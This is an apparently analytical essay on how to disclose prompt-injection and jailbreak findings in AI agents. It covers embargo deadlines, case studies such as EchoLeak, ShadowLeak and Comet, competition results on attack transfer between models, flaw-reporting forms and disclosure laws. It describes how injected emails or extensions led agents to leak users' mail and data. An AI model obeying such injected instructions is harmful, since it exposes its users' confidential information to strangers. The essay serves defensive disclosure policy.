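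Another remedy is to write the criteria down in advance, so that outsiders can object when a publisher departs from them. MLCommons uses questions about each hazard. The research group Transluce sets out general criteria in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance warning of a flaw if people widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, attackers could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific and feasible fix exists. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared scale for jailbreaks in November 2026. The scale grades jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

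Publishers still disagree about how much to disclose, despite written criteria. MLCommons withholds individual models' results on weapons, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives separate chemical and biological results for 54 models while keeping its test questions private. In November 2026, the tracker put the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, names two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose safeguards against chemical, biological or cyber misuse each broke for under $300.

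Either list could help someone find a model to misuse, but it could also help a company choose a model, and a poor score gives the developer a reason to improve. That reason is stronger when the developer runs the model, because it can then change the model for everyone at once. All eight models MLCommons tested were open-weight, so its caution about naming the weakest is easier to defend.

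## The case for telling the vendor first

A vendor that runs its own model can change it for everyone at once, but it has to know what to change. If the security firm sends its 12 successful emails to the assistant's vendor in private, the vendor can start on a repair before attackers have the emails. The firm publishes later, once the repair is in place or a deadline has passed. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. How well this works for findings about agents depends mostly on whether the vendor can repair the weakness or only make attacks succeed less often.

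### From private report to public advisory

ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), is the international standard for vulnerability disclosure. ISO confirmed it in 2024 but now lists it for revision. The identical American edition, ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019), defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions in a product that violate "an implicit or explicit security policy". This definition is broad enough to cover an email assistant that follows instructions from strangers, even if its code contains no mistakes.

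The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work among a finder, a reporter, a vendor, a coordinator and a deployer. For the email assistant, the security firm is both finder and reporter, the assistant's maker is the vendor, and a law firm that installs the assistant is a deployer. A coordinator is an outside body that can pass on reports and manage the response when a flaw affects several vendors.

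The firm first sends the maker a report. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product's full name, the version tested, the conditions an attacker needs and, if possible, a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw). The private report therefore contains both target details and attack details, whatever the public sees later. The maker acknowledges the report, and its engineers check that the attack works. They decide how urgent the report is compared with others, then develop and test a repair. The firm confirms that the repair works.

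Both sides keep the details private during this period, called the embargo. When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that normally covers the affected products, the impact, the severity and the remedy. The firm publishes its own account at the same time or later. Deployers then apply the fix, unless the vendor hosts the product and has already updated it.

ANSI cautions that no single fixed process can suit every disclosure. Its steps do not specify how long the embargo should last or who decides.

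### What a deadline changes

Under the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor set the date. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore gives vendors a deadline, and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the current terms. Counting from the day the vendor receives the report, they work like this:

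| What the vendor does | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Misses day 90 but, with Project Zero's agreement, releases a fix by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix by day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Says it will not fix the flaw | When it refuses |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

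The deadline makes stalling pointless for the vendor, because the details will be published anyway. If the vendor releases a fix by then, the details stay secret for another 30 days so that users can update. The reporter can't publish immediately, but no longer has to negotiate each extension or depend on the vendor's goodwill. The threat of publication still gives the vendor a reason to act, but the reporter is less likely to have to carry it out.

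Project Zero's figures suggest that vendors who are told first usually fix a flaw before it is published. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures come from the team that designed the policy, and there is no comparison group, so vendors might have fixed some of the flaws just as quickly without a deadline. Project Zero also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without deadlines, so its policy may delay fixes for flaws that other people report.

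Even at Google, the deadline doesn't guarantee prompt repairs. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median repair time of 42 days. Counting the reports still open would probably raise the median. Six more reports had passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

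### Why agents need the head start

Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports are hard for attackers to use. A report typically discloses only one part of what an attacker needs, and turning that into a working attack takes substantial further research. Anyone who could do that research could usually have built a similar attack without the report. Project Zero says less capable attackers wait for flaws that need little extra work.

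The 12 emails are what those attackers are waiting for, so an embargo protects an agent's users more than it protects users of most software Project Zero tests. For the same reason, publishing at the deadline without a fix would be more dangerous.

A vendor can also deploy a fix to a hosted agent faster than to ordinary software, because it can change its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. When a patch for ordinary software is released, attackers study it to find the flaw it closes, and The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that language models have made this much faster. A change on the vendor's servers gives attackers no patch file to study, although they can still probe the product and notice that it behaves differently.

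The same article covers security researcher Himanshu Anand's objection to long embargoes. He argues that the 90-day window rests on outdated assumptions, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it. If attackers already have the emails, the embargo leaves users uninformed and protects nobody. Project Zero agrees that attackers often find the same flaws, but sees this as a reason to have deadlines at all.

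It is hard to say how often attackers rediscover prompt injections. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed produced five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. In four of the groups, including the one that worked most widely, one person submitted all the attacks, while nine people contributed to the fifth. That suggests an embargo on a particular text can give the vendor useful time before someone else finds it, although another attacker could succeed with a different text.

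### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

Disclosures about commercial agents have moved at very different speeds.

| Case | Private report | Repair | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | First attempt in April, full fix in May | 11 June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | Early August | September 2025 |
| Prompt injection in Perplexity's Comet browser | 25 July 2025 | 27 and 28 July | August 2025 |

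The start-up Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider obtain confidential data from a company's Copilot by sending an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open or click. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. The process took about five months in total, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

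Aim waited for the full repair before publishing. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates that repair to May and the advisory to 11 June, and describes the case as a disclosure that prevented harm. Microsoft reported no sign that attackers had used the flaw. Project Zero's 90-day limit would have expired in April, or on 1 May at the latest. Had Aim applied it, Aim would have published a working attack while the first fix was still incomplete, unless Microsoft had qualified for the short grace period. The case supports some flexibility for new types of flaw, though Microsoft might also have moved faster with a deadline.

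Microsoft published an advisory, but it is of limited use for identifying what was vulnerable. The public record in the GCVE vulnerability database names Microsoft 365 Copilot but gives only a dash for the version. Customers couldn't have acted on a version number, because Microsoft had already changed the service, and heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* describes the notice as being for transparency only. But a researcher comparing Copilot before and after the repair would still need to know which version was which. The severity is also unsettled. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

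That paper also gives the dates for ShadowLeak, a flaw that exposed data from Gmail accounts users had connected to ChatGPT's research agent. The agent sent the data out from the service's side, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. This is a drawback of the embargo, because for about two months users couldn't have detected an attack and had no warning that might have led them to disconnect their mail. The published evidence doesn't show that attackers used the flaw against the public.

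Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reports that Perplexity made an initial fix two days after Brave reported the flaw and a fuller one a day later. On 11 August, Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish, and it confirmed the patch. Its retest could show only that the reported attack no longer worked, not that Comet would resist others. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Brave found further flaws in Comet on 1 October. When Brave published later that month, Willison couldn't tell from its post whether the vendors had fixed the newly reported bugs.

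Brave is also a competitor. Chaikin and Sahib describe the Comet flaw in *Agentic Browser Security*, a post that also announces Brave's work on its own browsing agent. A rival has an interest in publicising a flaw, which is a good reason to settle the disclosure timetable in advance. Publication seems to have helped other companies too. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, one of Brave's researchers says that OpenAI adopted several of the team's recommendations when it released ChatGPT Atlas.

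A case from July 2026 shows why an advisory may need to include the settings that affect a flaw's severity. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security had published a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could make the assistant read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because the assistant didn't check that requests came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. If a notice named only the product, users wouldn't learn about that difference and would have no reason to turn the setting off.

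### Flaws a vendor can patch and weaknesses it can only reduce

The Claude for Chrome flaw is in the harness and has a conventional fix. Once the code checks where a request came from, a forged request fails every time, whatever the model would have done with it. The same is true of many permission faults. If the email assistant's maker removes the exemption for past correspondents, the harness will require approval before sending mail to any of them. The firm can confirm the change in an afternoon, and the maker can truthfully report the fault as fixed.

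A model's tendency to obey injected instructions is different, because it comes from training and is a matter of probability. This makes even validating a report harder. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an email works half the time, an engineer who tries it once has a 50% chance of concluding that the report is wrong. In five independent tries, it would work at least once about 97% of the time.

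Confirming a repair is harder still. Suppose retraining cuts that email's success rate from 50% to 5%. If the firm retests it ten times, there is a 60% chance that all ten attacks fail and the firm declares the weakness fixed. It would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even then, it would have tested only one email, and an attacker could write a new one.

The team reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken part, and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one. That is a large reduction, but it doesn't fix the vulnerability, and it probably overstates the improvement, since nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

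EchoLeak involved both kinds of problem. Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found, which is all that "fixed" means in an advisory of this kind. But Gruss traced the underlying weakness to agents that process trusted and untrusted data together, and thought a lasting remedy would need either added controls or a new design.

Deadlines work by pushing a vendor to do something it could have done sooner. When no repair exists, they can't have that effect, and publishing on day 90 might only help attackers. But the vendor can nearly always do something else, such as requiring confirmation before the assistant sends mail or stopping it from reading messages from strangers, though these changes make the assistant less convenient to use. A deadline can still speed up the decision to make them. The firm could therefore use its report to ask for a date for the permission changes and a measured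 reduction in the attack success rate by a later date.

A vendor may also deny that the behaviour is a vulnerability. PPC Land reports that Perplexity allegedly found "no security impact" in reports of a separate attack on Comet and marked them "not applicable". Project Zero would publish after such an answer, reasoning that a bug with no security impact needs no secrecy. It says this has made vendors assess its reports more carefully. If the firm published the 12 emails, though, users would suffer for the vendor's mistake. The firm could instead publish the vendor's denial and the success rate, and withhold the emails.

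### One attack and many vendors

So far, the firm has had one vendor to tell. The competition shows how unusual that may be.

Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. There were 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a graphical interface. The models appeared under random names so that participants couldn't choose a target by reputation. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their extra filters, so the results apply to the models, not to complete products.

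Participants successfully attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model, in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, in 13. Agents with tools were the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents using graphical interfaces and 2.51% for coding agents. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. This is another reason to doubt that fixing the reported attacks would be enough.

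The reruns then tested whether attacks that beat one model also worked on others. All 2,679 attacks had already beaten at least one model, so success rates were much higher than in the competition itself. The attacks worked 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, for example, but only 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across nine models and 21 scenarios.

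This is a problem for any rule that times publication from one vendor's fix. Suppose Anthropic repairs Opus against those 44 attacks and the finder publishes them 30 days later. Opus users are safe from them, but users of every other model are exposed to attacks that work about half the time or more. Attacks that work on the best-defended product are the riskiest to publish, even though its vendor may be the quickest to respond.

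So before publishing, the firm should try its 12 emails on other companies' assistants and tell every vendor whose product fails. According to ANSI's text, coordinated disclosure is especially important when several vendors are affected. But each new recipient makes a leak more likely. By default, Project Zero shares its reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when others received them. Coordination also takes time. When Project Zero found Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, Google extended the deadline to 216 days.

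Dziemian and colleagues decided what to share with each recipient based on what that recipient could do with the data. They gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full dataset to the UK institute and to CAISI, which plans to use it to improve its tests. Other researchers can ask the team to run an evaluation on the 2,679 attacks. The paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the developers that helped with the design, but not Google, so it is unclear whether Google received the roughly 1,700 successful attacks on its model.

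The 95 attacks the team published all targeted Qwen, and the team left out any that also worked on a closed model in transfer tests. This is a sensible way to limit the harm to other vendors, but it gives less protection to people who run Qwen themselves, since the attacks still work on their copies. The paper also sets no date for releasing the rest, so the arrangement includes the private reporting of coordinated disclosure but lacks the deadline that motivates vendors to act.

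### When the result is a comparison

Telling the vendor first was designed for reports of a particular flaw in a particular product. A competition produces 13 success rates that buyers want to compare. If each vendor gets time to make repairs first, the organisers must either wait for the slowest or publish while some vendors are still working. By then, the quickest vendors may have replaced the models tested, and the published ranking would include models that buyers can no longer get.

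Advance notice can also distort the next comparison, because developers can train against attacks they receive privately just as they can against published ones. The organisers plan to write new scenarios for each round, which should limit the distortion.

Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by disclosing the rates and the attacks separately. Project Zero has been trying something similar since July 2025. Within about a week of sending a report, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but nothing about the flaw. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The firm could likewise publish its 12% figure, the version it tested and the date of its report while keeping the emails under embargo.

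A success rate reveals more than the existence of a report, since attackers as well as buyers can use it to compare products. A vendor might reasonably ask for a few days to check the measurement, because a judge's errors could make its product look worse than it is. But the vendor has a much weaker case for delaying the figure until it has improved the product, since the figure describes what customers are using now.

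### Customers who keep the old version

A fix protects only people who receive it. Project Zero's trial is meant to shorten what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier finishing a fix and other companies building it into their products. Agents have a similar gap. If the maker of the email assistant buys its model from another company, that company may release a more resistant version months before the maker adopts it.

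The maker may have good reasons to wait before switching to a new model. The new model can break features that worked with the old one, and a security evaluation the maker has just paid for applies only to the version tested. Keeping a fixed version makes tests repeatable, but it also preserves weaknesses that the supplier has already reduced in newer versions. Outsiders can seldom see how long those weaknesses remain. Project Zero's tracker lists the date the first user's device was protected as "Unknown" for 46 of its 57 closed reports.

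CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers if deployers can't deal with it. For the email assistant, the 30-day countdown should therefore start when the maker's customers get the improved version, not when the model's developer releases it. If the maker hosts the assistant, it can set that date itself by retiring the old version. If customers run the assistant on their own machines, as with the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, some will never update. An embargo can give the others time to update, but the firm can't wait until every old copy is gone.

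## What existing reporting systems and laws ask for

So far the security firm has decided for itself what to disclose about the email assistant, and when. Several forms, guidelines and laws could decide part of this for the firm or for the companies it reports to. Most were designed for things like software bugs, harmful events or very capable models rather than agent evaluations, so they usually call for the product's name but seldom for its full configuration. None requires anyone to publish a working attack.

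### Reports of a single flaw

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed a standard report for anyone who finds a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, list its contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policies it violates, and tags that help recipients set priorities. If the flaw is in the system's outputs, the reporter should also measure how often the bad output appears. This measurement suits prompt injection because a single failed test of one of the 12 emails proves little.

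The group also wanted a central body to pass each report to everyone affected, including the model's developer, the companies that build on it and government agencies. The security firm then wouldn't have to find every vendor whose assistant obeys the same emails. The central body would also set a delay before the public could see the report, and help handle requests to extend it.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, puts part of this plan into practice. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) audited 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and the rest belong to security organisations such as CERT/CC or to projects that catalogue AI flaws and incidents. The shortest form has seven fields, and the longest, from MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems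 accept anonymous reports, and nine provide some way to make a report public.

The audit's most relevant finding is that most forms collect only the model's name, or leave its version and other details to a free-text box. Developers told the team that to fix a flaw they also need to know the version, the reporter's location and how the reporter reached the model, for instance through a website or inside another company's product. An engineer who receives a report about "Claude" could easily test the wrong version, see the attack fail and close the case.

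Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients said they need to know this, and it matters for an embargo.

FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow.

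The form has six compulsory fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. It can have up to 30 fields in total, including steps to reproduce the flaw, figures on how often it occurs, evidence files and the reporter's plans for publication. At the end, the reporter can download the report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and choose who should receive it.

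The security firm could complete all six compulsory fields without giving the assistant's dated release, its permissions or any of the 12 emails. The paper's sample report gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a product name that covered several dated releases. The requirements are loose partly by design, because security researchers who tried early prototypes warned that long forms would put people off, though the companies receiving reports wanted more detail. A short form makes sense for a member of the public who happens to find a problem, but a professional tester already has the details and has little excuse for leaving them out of a private report.

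The technical design would also give developers the full technical details but give incident databases only what is public. If that works as planned, the firm could write one report and still keep its emails out of public records.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the tool on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). For the others, it gives the reporter a list of suggested recipients and a file to send. Even that could save time, since they estimate that filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

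Under one planned reporting route, specialists at CERT/CC will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue the public identifiers the software industry uses to track vulnerabilities.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. They warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the tool doesn't keep reports by default. The tool also doesn't format reports for regulators, so a company legally required to notify a regulator would have to do so separately.

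### Records of incidents

Incident databases record harm that has happened, and some also accept reports of dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. The AI Incident Database collects cases reported in the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, has designed a common framework for incident reports. The OECD has no public submission form, but some governments, including the Dutch, use the framework to share information internally.

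In the audit, the AI Incident Database's form has 19 fields covering nine kinds of information, and the OECD framework has 29 fields covering 21 kinds. Each requires only seven fields to be filled in. Because the OECD framework covers more kinds of information, its records would usually include much more about what happened and who was harmed.

Neither total shows that a reader could work out which set-up had failed. The audit's checklist has a single category for identifying the system, with "GPT-4" as an example answer. It has no category for the system prompt, permissions or sampling settings, so a form could score well without fields for any of them. The AI Incident Database is also limited by its dependence on news coverage, because journalists seldom know exactly which release of a model was involved. A law firm could learn from its records that email assistants have leaked mail, but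 probably not whether the assistant it is considering has the same weakness.

Some official definitions of an incident leave out prompt injection. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. But the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction.

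That line makes sense if the agencies mainly want reports of agents that break their operators' limits unprompted. It also means a company could follow the guidance fully and never report that a stranger's email had made its agent send out a client's files.

### What developers publish about their agents

Flaw and incident reports describe failures, so a buyer who wants to know how an agent performed across a whole test depends on what its developer chooses to publish. For most agents, that is very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined the public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

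| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| No published internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

A system card is a document describing a product's risks and the tests its developer ran. Four agents had their own cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), although a case study in the same paper counts only two. Other developers either published nothing comparable or relied on a card for the underlying model.

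More than half of these agents had a channel for reporting flaws, but developers had published internal safety results for only five. Developers seem much more willing to receive private reports of weaknesses than to publish measurements of them. Private reports help the vendor fix flaws, but they don't help a law firm compare two assistants.

The Index's eight safety fields were empty 66% of the time for enterprise agents, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Nine of the agents let the customer choose among models from different providers, so a single attack success rate could not describe any of these products. Most of the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model's card covers only that component, and the company that added the system prompt, tools and permissions may publish no tests. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that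 no single company involved is clearly responsible for evaluating the finished agent.

A company with an empty field in the Index may still have done testing, because the researchers recorded only public information. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. The figures are also nearly a year old, and developers have released several generations of models since then.

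Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a developer can disclose about prompt injection without publishing attacks. Its details about the attempts, the scanners and the attacker's training let readers judge how hard the testers tried. Readers would also need the scenarios and the attacks to repeat the test.

A strength of OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent is that it evaluates the agent as a product in its own right. Staufer and colleagues note that its tests include jailbreaks, hallucinations and cyber capabilities. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also specific to an agent. But each company chooses which tests to include and how to describe them, so readers can't assume that percentages in different cards measure the same thing.

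### Guidance on writing the report

Guidance from standards bodies and government institutes could make these reports more consistent. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators disclose six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. For the email assistant, these disclosures would show that the testers had never seen the system prompt. Such details help a buyer interpret the 12% figure and seem unlikely to help an attacker.

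The US government's guidance goes further, with CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* encouraging evaluators to share transcripts of their tests so that outsiders can look for mistakes and confirm that everyone ran a test under the same conditions. CAISI learned this from its own work, when it ran SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't state a preferred setting.

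Public transcripts also let people reassess old results. After someone discovered that agents could find SWE-bench answers in a project's later history, others checked the posted logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

CAISI was writing about tests of ability, in which a transcript might give away an answer. A transcript from a prompt injection test might contain an attack that still works, so CAISI's alternatives for evaluators who can't share everything fit better there. Those evaluators can release transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or publish the configuration and explain how they reviewed the transcripts. The security firm could do the second by publishing the assistant's version, tools and permissions, along with its method for checking successes, while keeping the transcripts private.

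Most other official guidance doesn't cover attacks on agents. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft that covers agents as well as models and includes a part on reporting results. The draft deals only with automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. It therefore doesn't cover a test in which the firm's staff write 100 emails by hand, though much of its advice would probably still apply.

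The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine national governments and the EU work together on evaluation methods, published its own guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes adversarial testing and agent evaluations from its scope, but notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It recommends that evaluators who revise their procedure during a test record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would be especially useful for adaptive attacks, which are a series of such revisions. A summary of the changes would show readers how persistent the attacker was, even if the firm left out the wording of every email.

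NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also has a draft on public documentation, but it covers only datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a filter that checks the model's outputs. They explain that if they included one surrounding component, they would have no principled place to stop, and that too little literature exists to standardise the documentation of whole systems. The template therefore leaves out the system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards. The draft acknowledges that evaluation results that help users choose a model can also help malicious actors.

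Canada's ISED comes closest to covering the email assistant because its advice extends to system prompts and settings. It makes transparency the default and expects more evaluators to use templates, including one from CAISI. It also warns that rigid rules could encourage companies to game them.

An international standard on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is also under development, and ISO lists a draft from a working group. It will cover quality and safety tests of generative AI systems, including how to document them. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the page on which the British standards body invited comments on the proposal, describes a standard for systems that take in text and return text, so it may offer little guidance on an assistant's power to send mail. The standard also won't prescribe quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so two reports could both conform while resting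 on very different amounts of testing.

### What the laws make public

All of this guidance is voluntary. The main laws place duties on companies that make or sell AI, not on outside testers, and most of the new AI-specific rules apply only to developers of the largest models. Most of those rules will not apply to the assistant's maker if it buys its model from another company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a report with the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state the extent to which outside evaluators were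 involved.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Stolen email would rarely cause harm close to that scale. A developer could therefore comply without publishing any prompt injection results, let alone the system prompt and tools it used in testing.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Because the law covers trade secrets, a company may remove a detail for commercial reasons even if that detail would be useless to an attacker.

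Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and are exempt from public records requests. They include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description of the event, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require a configuration. The office will publish only anonymised summaries.

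New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, its rules on publication largely follow California's SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. The amendments replaced much of that version with language modelled on SB 53, which has no such requirement.

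The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for much more detail, but most of it is not made public. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report describes the model's versions and safeguards and includes its system prompt. It also contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more.

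The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks the Code covers. Developers may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Because the AI Office receives the samples and the system prompt, its officials might be able to reproduce a test that nobody else can.

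The Code concentrates on four large-scale risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is relevant to prompt injection mainly when an injection could contribute to one of these risks. After a serious incident, developers have two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. They later add an analysis of the cause that includes, where possible, the inputs that led to the harmful output. The AI Office could therefore receive the text of an attack, but the Code doesn't require its publication.

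Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a major disruption. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk in any case.

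The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to apply to the assistant's maker, because it covers software sold in the EU regardless of the size of the model inside. It covers apps that users install and the online services those apps need, but generally not products that exist only as websites. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves.

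The firm's 12 successes wouldn't trigger this duty, since an authorised test isn't an attack. If a criminal used one of the emails against a law firm, the maker would have to report the general nature of the vulnerability and of the exploit, but it wouldn't have to publish the email.

From 11 December 2027, the same law will also require manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure policy and to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. The information must let users identify the affected product and understand how severe the vulnerability is. A manufacturer that can justify a delay may wait to publish until users have had a chance to install the update. This arrangement is similar to the embargo that security researchers already use, and it has the same difficulty with prompt injection. The duty to publish begins when a security update is available, but a manufacturer that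 has only made an attack less likely to succeed could argue that it hasn't fixed anything yet.

The table compares the main schemes on the details that matter for an agent evaluation. "Not specified" means the scheme doesn't single out the item, although a reporter could still include it.

| Scheme | Model version | System prompt | Tools and permissions | Safeguards | Attack texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
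| Most of the 12 forms in the audit | Model name, or free text | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Varies |
| FLARE-AI | System required; exact release not enforced | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Optional, in the steps to reproduce |
| ISED guidance | Public | Public | Public if they affect results | Public if they affect results | Developers and trusted bodies |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Public report for each new or substantially modified model | Not specified | Not specified | Public summary of steps against catastrophic risk | Not specified |
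| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | In samples, and after serious incidents |
| EU Code, public summary | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | High-level description | Not specified |
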